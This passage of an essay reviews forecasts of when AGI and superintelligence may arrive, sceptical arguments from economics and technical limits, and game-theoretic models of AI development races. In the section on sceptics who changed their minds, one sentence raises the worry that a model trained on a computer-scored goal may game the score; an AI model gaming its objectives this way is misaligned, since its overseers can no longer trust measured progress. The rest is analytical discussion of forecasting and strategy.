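A single date from such a survey could therefore be off by a decade or more for reasons unrelated to AI. Changes between surveys with the same wording are more informative. Even the longer of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 answer of 37 years.

### Forecasts from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute asked about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026, and defined it as a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour.

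The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median year is 2047.

Treating those medians as one person's forecast and multiplying by 80% gives overall chances of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The chance of AGI then reaches 50% in the late 2050s rather than in 2050, but a 20% chance within 13 years is still substantial.

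The question is odd because panelists must predict the panel's future opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute made an error in how it presented the answers to an earlier question of this type, and it revised its first report and the accompanying post, *Introducing LEAP*, after criticism from titotal and others.

The panel's expectations of AI's impact have risen only slightly. Its experts and superforecasters rated the likely impact of AI by 2040 on a ten-point scale in summer 2025 and again nine months later. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The next wave, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covered catastrophes, cybercrime and other harms instead of AGI dates.

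Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from anyone who submits them. According to Grace and colleagues, its median forecast for AGI moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. Sarma and colleagues describe a larger move, from about 50 years away to about five, on questions that set specific thresholds for "weak" and "strong" AGI. Some of the criteria include robotics, so a system that could do all office work might fail them. A system that passed might still be worse than the best tenth of lawyers or engineers. Metaculus and LEAP dates can therefore differ even when the forecasters agree about how AI will develop.

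*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the expectations of Anthropic's staff with those of the American public. Among staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half of staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

Anthropic published these results in October 2026, but *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary, dates the fieldwork to August. Anthropic polled 1,334 of its employees, and the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an online panel. When Morning Consult repeated the questions with 7,613 adults in September, 44% expected a Nobel-level discovery, up from 39%.

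Between 12% and 21% of adults answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the analysis leaves those answers out. Counting them would lower the 39% to between 31% and 34%. Employees could skip questions but had no "don't know" option. The gap between the two groups is too large for this difference to explain much of it.

### Who answers

Published surveys probably include too few of the people who work closest to the most advanced models. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) found that people who answered a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers were more likely to work in academia, and had less-cited work, than those who did not. In the 2023 survey, authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted. Grace and colleagues checked whether such differences distorted their results and found no sign of a large effect.

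Only 7.6% of the survey's respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. Enthusiasts or campaigners are therefore less likely to have dominated the sample, but most of the 2,778 experts were giving a fairly quick opinion on a subject outside their own research.

LEAP's members forecast regularly, so they have had more practice. They are also a broader group than "expert" might suggest. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people working in industry, 60 economists and 97 think tank researchers. This mix is better suited to a question about every non-physical occupation than to one about how quickly AI research will speed up.

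Anthropic's staff use strong models all day, but they also chose to work at a company whose success depends on rapid progress. Their answers are good evidence of what insiders believe but weaker evidence that those beliefs are correct.

Even within one panel, experts disagree a lot, and the median doesn't show it. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attribute roughly half of the variation in expert forecasts to differences between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty.

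### The record so far

Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2050, so the evidence about how accurate forecasters are comes from nearer milestones. Several of these arrived much sooner than forecasters expected.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a four-month tournament on existential risks with 169 forecasters, about half of them superforecasters (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). One question was about AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a standard AI systems reached in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute later reported that superforecasters had given this only a 2.3% chance and experts in the field only 8.6%.

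AI's progress in mathematics has continued to surprise forecasters. The researchers in the 2023 survey expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing open problem. In 2025 LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. In November 2026 a proof found with AI settled one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. This is consistent with the forecast, but an expert who had spread the 60% evenly over the period would have given only about a 5% chance of a solution by that date.

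A model has also already come close to LEAP's newest forecasts. In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. Experts predicted 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5, when the longest at the survey's opening was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

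The same experts gave even odds that a model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030. Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was about five times its 80% horizon. If that ratio also holds for the newest models, whose 50% horizon is about a working week, their 80% horizon is already close to eight hours. This comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks since then.

Forecasters have erred in both directions. Researchers' forecasts for 15 of the 18 specific tasks in AI Impacts' 2016 survey had moved later by 2023. A few memorable surprises in mathematics and software, where computers can check the answers, are also weak evidence about progress in law or management. Still, the known errors give more reason to move the panels' dates earlier than later.

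Müller and Bostrom cite work by Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and a co-author as evidence that forecasts about AI made before these surveys were often inaccurate. If predicted dates always cluster about 25 years ahead, as Müller and Bostrom warn, they reflect habit more than knowledge about AI. A partial test is to measure how many years away each group thought its milestone was.

| Forecast | Year of answers | Median date | Years away |
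|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | 2040 | 27 |
| AI Impacts, all tasks | 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| AI Impacts, all tasks | 2022 | 2060 | 37 |
| AI Impacts, all tasks | 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| Metaculus, AGI | 2023 | 2039 | 16 |
| Metaculus, AGI | 2025 | 2031 | 6 |
| LEAP experts, if AGI arrives this century | 2026 | 2050 | 24 |
| LEAP superforecasters, same condition | 2026 | 2047 | 21 |

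Three of the eight distances, including the newest one from experts, are close to 25 years, which is a reason to be somewhat suspicious of the 2050 date. But the AI Impacts distance nearly halved in seven years and the Metaculus distance fell by ten years over two years, so these forecasters were not simply repeating "25 years".

### Why panels and modellers are two decades apart

The gap is recent. Grace and colleagues note that in 2023 explicit models mostly gave later dates than human judgment did. The models' medians ran from the 2050s to beyond the year 3000, while groups of forecasters and AI safety experts mostly said around 2040. Since then, the modellers' dates have moved to within a few years of the present, but LEAP's forecasts have not made the same shift.

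Definitions explain part of the difference. Lifland and colleagues' November forecast was for TED-AI, which must match the best specialists, while LEAP's system only has to be better than strong professionals. But LEAP's system must meet that standard in *every* non-physical occupation, and it must also be on sale and affordable. LEAP's experts also had to allow for wars, regulation and deliberate slowdowns, whereas Lifland and colleagues assumed no substantial slowdown.

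Suppose a company could build TED-AI in 2028, a slowdown delays it by five years, and another three years pass before it is cheap and widely sold. That gives 2036, which is still 14 years before the experts' median. Most of the gap must therefore come from different beliefs about AI.

The time-horizon question isolates one of those beliefs, because everyone was predicting the same measurement. Going from 1.5 hours to eight takes 2.4 doublings. Counting from April 2026, horizons would reach eight hours in early 2027 if they doubled every four months, and in autumn 2027 if they doubled every seven months, the old rate. The superforecasters' median of 2028 was close to the slower trend. The experts' median of 2030 makes sense only if they expected progress to slow substantially or doubted that the trend meant much.

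Experts also disagree about how much progress would speed up once AI does most AI research. In the 2023 survey, 29% of the researchers who answered thought it likely that automating AI research this way would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years, and 47% thought it unlikely. Their median chance of vastly superhuman AI within two years of human-level AI was 10%. Lifland gives a 60% chance of getting from an Automated Coder to superintelligence in under three years. He starts from a lower milestone than the survey does, so their disagreement is larger than the gap between 10% and 60%. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on interviews with 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities, found them divided over timelines and over whether an intelligence explosion is possible.

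Access to better information might narrow the gap but probably would not close it. Anthropic's staff and the public largely agreed about what AI can do now but differed over what it will do by 2030. Sarma and colleagues observe that people who have similar training, work in the same organisation and see the same data often reach very different conclusions.

Conditional forecasts can help find the source of a disagreement. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot in which eight experts and ten superforecasters predicted how much AI progress would speed up under several hypothetical conditions. LEAP could now do the same using METR's actual estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic. A panelist who accepts that the pace of progress there has doubled and still forecasts 2050 must expect the acceleration to fade or other kinds of work to be much harder to automate than AI research.

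## Economic and technical evidence for later dates

People who expect superintelligence decades from now, or never, reject different parts of the argument for early dates. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams splits that argument into three claims: AI will soon automate AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very soon after it arrives. The first two claims are about capability, as is evidence such as an AI proof of a famous conjecture. Slow productivity growth is mostly evidence about the third claim, which is about effects.

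### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case against the third claim. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect its transformative effects to take decades. They don't use "normal" to mean minor. Narayanan put AI on the scale of the Industrial Revolution in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote to machine-learning researchers.

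They describe four stages. Researchers improve AI's methods and capabilities, companies turn these into products, early adopters learn to use the products, and organisations restructure themselves around them. The last stage is the slowest. Electricity took decades to raise factories' productivity because owners at first only replaced their steam engines. Productivity rose once they realised they could send power wherever they needed it and rearranged their factories around assembly lines, which also required new ways of hiring and training. Narayanan thinks the equivalent stage has barely begun for AI, even in software.

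Software companies already have agents that write most of their code, so they are a good test of how much AI speeds up work. Narayanan divides a software engineer's work into deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering something the company can take responsibility for. Writing and debugging were perhaps a third of the work, so if AI reduced that third to nothing, projects would go only 1.5 times as fast.

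Unreliable agents are another obstacle. Of two agents with 70% accuracy, one might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, while the other might fail unpredictably at any task 30% of the time. A company can safely automate work with the first but not the second, and ordinary benchmarks give both the same score. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, while reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points. This is a good reason to expect companies to keep people in charge of important work for now, but a weaker reason to expect slow AI research, because a failed experiment does much less harm than a deleted customer database.

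### Doubts about superintelligence as a target

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the question of when superintelligence will arrive. Their 2025 essay calls the idea of superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They doubt that anyone can rank minds on a single scale of intelligence, and they think power, the ability to change one's surroundings, matters more. People gain power from tools, so they would compare AI with trained people who use tools rather than unaided humans. On many tasks, they expect AI to do little better than these people. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained teams at forecasting elections and similar events, because so much of the outcome is chance.

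Mathematics has turned out to have a lot of room for improvement on human performance. Levent Alpoge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which people had failed to do for more than 160 years. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #196*. A human took part, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's picture of people working with powerful tools, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that human performance is usually close to the best possible. The room for improvement probably varies a great deal between fields, and a forecaster who expects superintelligence at "virtually all" tasks has to assume that it exists in most of them.

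*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, argues that AGI is a flawed concept because humans are not truly general either. It proposes aiming instead for AI that can *learn* to exceed people at anything important that people do. Such a system would come close to superintelligence as most forecasters define it, so the disagreement is about how to describe and reach the goal, and the paper's argument is not evidence that the goal is far away.

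Narayanan and Kapoor have recently made more allowance for fast progress. In 2025 they rejected scenarios of fast takeoff, but in his keynote Narayanan defends their framework "unless and until" there is a break with the past, perhaps through AI that improves itself. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 10 November 2026), and are founding an organisation to track progress towards self-improvement. The study in which reviewers rejected both papers written by AI agents came from their own evaluation project, and they plan to repeat it with newer models.

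Narayanan still thinks forecasters skip steps. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. In a September comment on the same data, Narayanan pointed out that AI can take over tasks without taking over the whole process, and that a company can automate a process without making faster progress. The share of work at the highest level of automation was still zero. Narayanan expects people to keep the work that falls between tasks, which is hard to specify and therefore hard to hand over. METR's assessment, published six weeks later, is evidence that automation had sped up progress at Anthropic, at least on well-specified tasks, but it doesn't show whether people will remain the bottleneck.

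### The missing-ingredient argument

Other sceptics think current methods lack something that scaling will not supply. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel that AGI was still a decade away. The next month Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, told Patel that models generalise much worse than people.

The ability that people most often say models lack is continual learning, which means continuing to learn from experience after training ends. A new employee makes mistakes, gets feedback and becomes more useful over several months. A language model can take notes, but its underlying network normally stays the same from one job to the next. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, saw evidence of this problem in the fact that companies were paying other firms to build practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models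 in Excel. If models were about to learn like people, they could pick up these skills on the job, and the practice environments would be a waste of money.

Anthropic's researchers were more optimistic. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, chief executive Dario Amodei said there was some evidence that continual learning was easier than it seemed, and researcher Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In late November 2026, Patel still described models' lack of basic learning abilities as a handicap at work.

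LeCun has a more fundamental objection, which IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reported on 30 November. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens at about three bytes each, close to 100 terabytes and nearly all the public text on the internet. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries roughly two megabytes a second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

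A small child has already taken in as much raw data through vision as the largest models have through text. LeCun concludes that text alone will never lead to human-level AI.

The calculation compares amounts of data without accounting for how much a learner can get from them. Most of what a child sees in one second is nearly identical to what they saw the second before, and people who are blind from birth develop normal intelligence with far less sensory data. The conclusion also applies only to training on text, and companies now also train models on images and video, and by rewarding successful actions.

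LeCun's evidence from machines is stronger. IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports a talk in Seoul in October, where LeCun said that a teenager can learn to drive in a few hours, while no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. He accepts that language models excel at programming and mathematics, and attributes this to the predictable sequences in those fields. The physical world is much less predictable, so he wants "world models" that learn physical laws and predict the results of actions. Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) reports that he left Meta after 12 years to build them and raised a reported $1 billion.

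LeCun's explanation fits the Riemann proof, so his view is hard to refute with more mathematics. A fairer test is whether AI can cope with something unfamiliar. ARC-AGI-3 puts models in new interactive environments without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, humans could solve every environment, while leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. These environments are far simpler than a busy road, and companies may have trained models on similar ones. Still, the rise from under 1% to 70% in eight months is evidence against the view that current methods cannot learn new rules at all.

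Creativity is harder for AI. AI's results in mathematics mostly answer questions people had already asked. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of enquiry. Narayanan expects creativity to lag because nobody knows how to test for it.

### Sceptics who changed their minds

Dwarkesh Patel had been one of the most prominent defenders of the missing-ingredient argument. In June 2025 he explained why he did not think AGI was close, and he changed his mind only in the three months before his November 2026 forecast.

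Part of his reason was the speed of progress in mathematics. Models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, could barely solve high-school competition problems in 2024, and won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. In 2026, one solved a Millennium Prize Problem in 88 hours. Patel accepts Ord's point but thinks it matters less for AI research. A proof without a new idea may disappoint mathematicians, who want to understand new concepts, but AI companies want a lower error rate and will gladly use a method that nobody understands to get it.

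Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still considers current models worse than humans at almost everything and notes that GPT-6 cannot replace his video editor. But he now expects AI that is narrowly good at AI research to find the missing ingredients, during a year with as much progress as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

This depends on AI research being easy to check. Cindy Wu objected that most of the work is turning a vague goal into something a computer can score without the model gaming it. Patel replied that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how quickly it masters a new video game. He also argued that improvements tend to carry over to other tasks. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and it also worked for images.

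Patel's team also compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better designs did, and the data improved mainly through filtering and the use of model-generated text. Machine-learning researchers can do both without experts from other fields. This partly answers Tadepalli's objection that going from AI research to every other kind of mental work requires new data from each field. But learning to predict text differs from learning to do a surgeon's or a manager's job.

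A change of mind is weak evidence in itself. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed users in 2025, some of them moved towards the normal-technology view. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* warned even them that one product should not change anyone's view of where AI is heading. The same applies to people who revised their dates after a single METR report. Patel's revision has broader support, since he had been watching AI's progress in mathematics for months.

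### The hardest tasks limit the whole economy

Economists have an argument for slow effects that works even if AI becomes extremely capable. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones point out that when some goods become very cheap to produce, people spend a larger share of their money on everything else. Growth then depends on the tasks that are essential but hard to improve. A simple version is:

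growth in output = 1 / ((1 − s) + s / A)

Here, s is the share of the economy that AI takes over, and A is how many times more productive AI makes that share. The formula assumes that different kinds of output are poor substitutes for each other (an elasticity of 0.5) and that workers stay in their current jobs. The table shows the result when A is 100.

| Share of the economy AI takes over | Total output |
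|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 9 times |
| 99% | 50 times |

Patel estimates that information technology makes up about 1% of the economy, so even extraordinary progress in software would barely affect national output. This constraint weakens as AI takes over more work. If output doubled over ten years, it would grow by about 7% a year, faster than the United States has sustained in any peacetime decade. The argument therefore rules out an overnight explosion in output, but not enormous change.

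Forecasts of this kind are only as accurate as their estimate of how much AI reduces costs. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025), Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise American productivity by no more than 0.66% in total over ten years. He multiplied the 4.6% of tasks that he thought companies would profitably automate by average cost savings of 14.4%. He based the savings estimate on studies of early chatbots and writing assistants, done long before agents could work alone for days.

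Output per hour in American nonfarm businesses grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. That rate is at the low end of the range for the past two years and close to the average since the Second World War. This is good evidence that AI has not yet transformed the economy, but weak evidence against an SAR in 2027, because an acceleration confined to a few AI companies would be too small to see in national figures.

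### What interest rates imply

Financial markets offer another way to test the forecasts. In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* (2024), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should rise when people expect AI to transform the world. If people expect to be much richer soon, they have less reason to save now. If they expect AI to kill everyone, they have no reason to save at all. In both cases borrowers have to offer more to attract lenders. In the standard model:

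real interest rate ≈ impatience + θ × expected growth + annual risk of extinction

θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they become richer. If θ is 1 and expected growth rises from 2% to 10%, real rates should rise by eight percentage points. The three economists also found that countries with higher expected growth tend to have higher long-term real rates.

But investors are uncertain, which makes the effect much smaller. If a bond matures in T years, and there is a chance p that transformation or extinction makes its repayment worthless to its owner before then, its annual yield has to be higher by about −ln(1 − p) / T to compensate.

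| Chance before the bond matures | Extra yield, ten-year bond | Extra yield, 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

These are upper limits, because money would keep some value in a much richer world. The real yield on ten-year US government bonds was about 1.5% when Chow and colleagues first made their argument in January 2023. It reached 2.5% that October and was a little under 2% in late 2025. Investors were clearly not pricing in a 50% chance of transformation within ten years, but they could have been pricing in a 10% chance, which would move yields about as much as ordinary swings in rates do.

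*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, examines bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024 and finds that long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In the paper's model, this means investors came to expect less growth or to see extreme outcomes as less likely.

Markets could be wrong. An investor who foresaw an early transformation could bet on rising rates, but the bet would pay off only if other investors came to agree while money still mattered. Government borrowing and central banks also move rates. These yields predate METR's assessment of Anthropic and the proofs of 2026, so they are evidence of what investors believed about weaker systems.

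### Power, chips and money

Physical limits could delay superintelligence itself as well as its effects. According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, the International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030 under governments' stated policies. Enlit World puts 2025 use at about 485 terawatt-hours. AI facilities account for about three-quarters of the increase. The agency says slow grid connections and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment are holding back growth. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what local grids can support, and developers will not build all of them.

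Electricity use that doubles in five years grows about 15% a year, while the computing power used to train leading models has been growing three- to fourfold a year. More efficient chips make up part of the difference. If AI's electricity use grew fivefold in the five years to 2030, and chips did five times as much computing per unit of electricity, total AI computing would grow 25-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year. Companies could keep their largest training runs growing faster than that for a while, but only by using chips that would otherwise serve customers or run experiments.

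Funding is a less fixed limit because it depends on what investors believe. If the projected $4 trillion covers five years, it averages $800 billion a year. Three doublings would bring the annual total to $6.4 trillion, about a twentieth of world output.

These limits matter most towards the end of the decade. A forecast of an SAR in 2027 depends only on chips that companies already have or have ordered.

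### If AI research keeps speeding up

If research automation continues as METR measured it at Anthropic, the missing-ingredient argument becomes the hardest to defend, because its defenders would have to show that AI can't help find the ingredient. Narayanan doubts that AI will help, because individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse, because researchers who use similar models will tend to have similar ideas. Companies might then run many more experiments without finding a new approach. METR's estimate is some evidence against this, but a shortage of new ideas could take more than a year to show.

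Learning is also harder to speed up when a skill requires practice in the real world. *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, by Cotra and Narayanan, discusses products such as self-driving cars, which improve by failing in real conditions. Developers have to wait for those failures, and the public may not want to be test subjects. Better algorithms could reduce the number of failures a system needs to learn from. Until they do, AI could automate its own research well before it matches people at everything, which would widen the gap between SAR and TED-AI.

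Arguments that AI will change the wider economy slowly would hold almost as well for superintelligence. Developing a medical treatment often takes 10 to 15 years and trials on thousands of people, and a superintelligent system would still need to find out what a drug does in the human body. Kapoor and colleagues ask whether computer simulations or different regulation could shorten the trials. These obstacles would delay new treatments, but they would not stop a company from building superintelligence.

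Ege Erdil's forecasts for 2027 could soon test the technical doubts. Although his median forecast for full automation is 2040, he told Patel he expects that within a year AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If both happen, the gap LeCun describes between language and the physical world will look much smaller. If AI keeps solving famous mathematics problems but still can't control a robot well enough to fold laundry, the case for a long delay between automated research and superintelligence will be stronger.

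## How a date becomes an argument for a strategy

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause in AI development if every competitor paused too. He replied "I think so", and Dario Amodei agreed (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026). Both men expect very powerful AI within a few years and lead companies competing to build it. Paul Christiano, who thinks superintelligence could arrive within a year, wants a pause. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who also expected AGI soon, argued in 2024 that the United States had to build it before China did.

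An early date is compatible with all these positions. The plan people choose also depends on their values and on their beliefs about what others will do and how much their own actions can change. Sarma and colleagues note that a government official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecast may still weigh security against innovation differently.

### Build it first

The argument for building superintelligence first starts from the belief that someone will build it soon anyway. If the first system gives its owner a lasting advantage, the argument goes, a careful developer should have it rather than a careless one. An early date strengthens the argument because it leaves less time to reach an agreement that would stop everyone. *Against racing to AGI* quotes and disputes Aschenbrenner's claim that "the free world's very survival will be at stake".

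The argument that a careful developer should race to build superintelligence first depends on that developer staying careful. Precautions take time and computing power, so a developer that takes more of them than its rivals needs a lead to absorb the delay, and racing may use up that lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would shorten the time for alignment research (work on making AI pursue the goals its developers intend), divert resources from safety and make cooperation between the United States and China much harder. In the experiment described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. A laboratory game is weak evidence about companies, but it suggests that a developer may become less cautious if it loses its lead.

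### Go straight for it

A company taking a "straight shot" at superintelligence doesn't sell weaker products along the way, as other companies do. Safe Superintelligence Inc. is the best-known example. The strategy assumes that a company can learn to make superintelligence safe without first releasing weaker systems to the public. It is easier to finance when investors expect superintelligence soon, because they would wait only a few years for revenue.

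OpenAI made the opposite case in 2023. *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues that it is very hard to plan "in a vacuum" because most expert predictions about AI have been wrong. OpenAI also wrote that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. A straight-shot company could work with such models in private, but it couldn't easily reproduce millions of users finding failures that its own staff never thought to test for.

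### Stop or slow everyone

People who want to stop or slow AI development usually believe that safety research is not ready for an early arrival. Their plan also needs enough developers to stop together and be able to check on each other. Amodei's reservation at the forum was that an enforceable agreement to do this is very hard to get. An early date makes the agreement more urgent and leaves less time to negotiate it.

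Models differ on whether self-interest would stop a race to superintelligence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that it could lead two states, each choosing to race or pause, to a moratorium. Their choice depends on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm uncontrolled superintelligence would do and uncertainty about the technology. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the winner takes nearly everything, and a higher risk of catastrophe does not deter the race. Rivals deploy early even when they expect a negative payoff, because waiting means losing. A campaigner who hopes that fear will produce a treaty therefore has to believe that rivals could tolerate coming second.

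### Keep plans that work for many dates

Some actions are useful no matter when superintelligence arrives. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 405*, calls them "no regret" actions and gives examples such as independent testing of AI systems, better monitoring of the economy and stronger security at AI companies. RAND gives governments similar advice. Relying on such actions assumes that they are enough, even if superintelligence arrives early.

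Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought these measures would "almost certainly not" be sufficient if powerful systems arrived in 2026 or 2027. Governments might then want mandatory testing before release, and companies might need security so strict that it made their staff miserable. Both would be expensive mistakes if the systems arrived later, and could provoke a backlash against safety measures in general.

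### *Racing to the precipice*

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

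A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high μ means ability matters more than willingness to take risks.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose one of n teams lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. In exchange it accepts an extra danger of ε, which matters only if it would have won anyway, and the chance of that is 1/n. The gain and the cost balance when:

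s = μ / (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, teams choose complete safety. Adding teams makes each one less likely to win, so each has less to lose by cutting precautions. The table shows what the model's formulas give for μ = 2 and e = 1.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
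| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of rivals' capabilities is dangerous here because a leader that can see a close rival will cut precautions to stay ahead. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the level of enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1, a lead of 0.2 means an 80% chance of disaster. Less enmity helps a good deal. With e = 0.5, the bottom-right figure falls from 67% to 45%.

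However, extra teams make the race safer if teams know only their own capability and capability matters enough, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many others. Public knowledge can also be safer than private knowledge when both enmity and μ are low.

The model can't show whether an early date makes racing more dangerous, because it includes no dates and the race ends after each team makes one choice. It also assumes that a disaster hurts every team equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, and that teams know exactly how much danger each cut in safety adds. Real developers disagree about that, and the most optimistic may cut the most. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications, such as giving every team the same enmity towards every other. The precise percentages mean little, but the model does show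 how teams can choose a dangerous course even when they all understand the danger.

### Races that unfold over time

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms keep advancing until each decides to stop for good, and the risk of disaster depends on how far the leader has gone. When the risk is low compared with the profits, each firm continues whatever the other does. When it is high, each wants to stop if the other does too, which is what Hassabis and Amodei said they wanted.

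This race is safer when each firm can watch its rival. A firm that stops knows its rival will see this and stop too, so the race ends by a definite point. If news of a stop travels too slowly, both firms may race forever, and disaster is then certain. This is consistent with the 2013 result that information about a rival's capability is dangerous, because the useful information here is whether the rival has stopped. But faster detection can backfire when the firms only partly trust each other, since each would rather wait for the other to stop first.

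The two kinds of information are hard to separate in practice. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) considers a laboratory that publishes a warning about a hazard in its system. Advanced projects find dangerous capabilities more often, so a competitor can also infer from the warning that the laboratory is probably far along. The competitor may speed up, although the confirmed hazard is also a reason for caution.

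*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that splitting the same resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. It also finds that above a certain market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates that three competing companies would take 18 months to get from an Automated Coder to TED-AI, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. A common rule limiting their research would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly and most of the benefit is lost.

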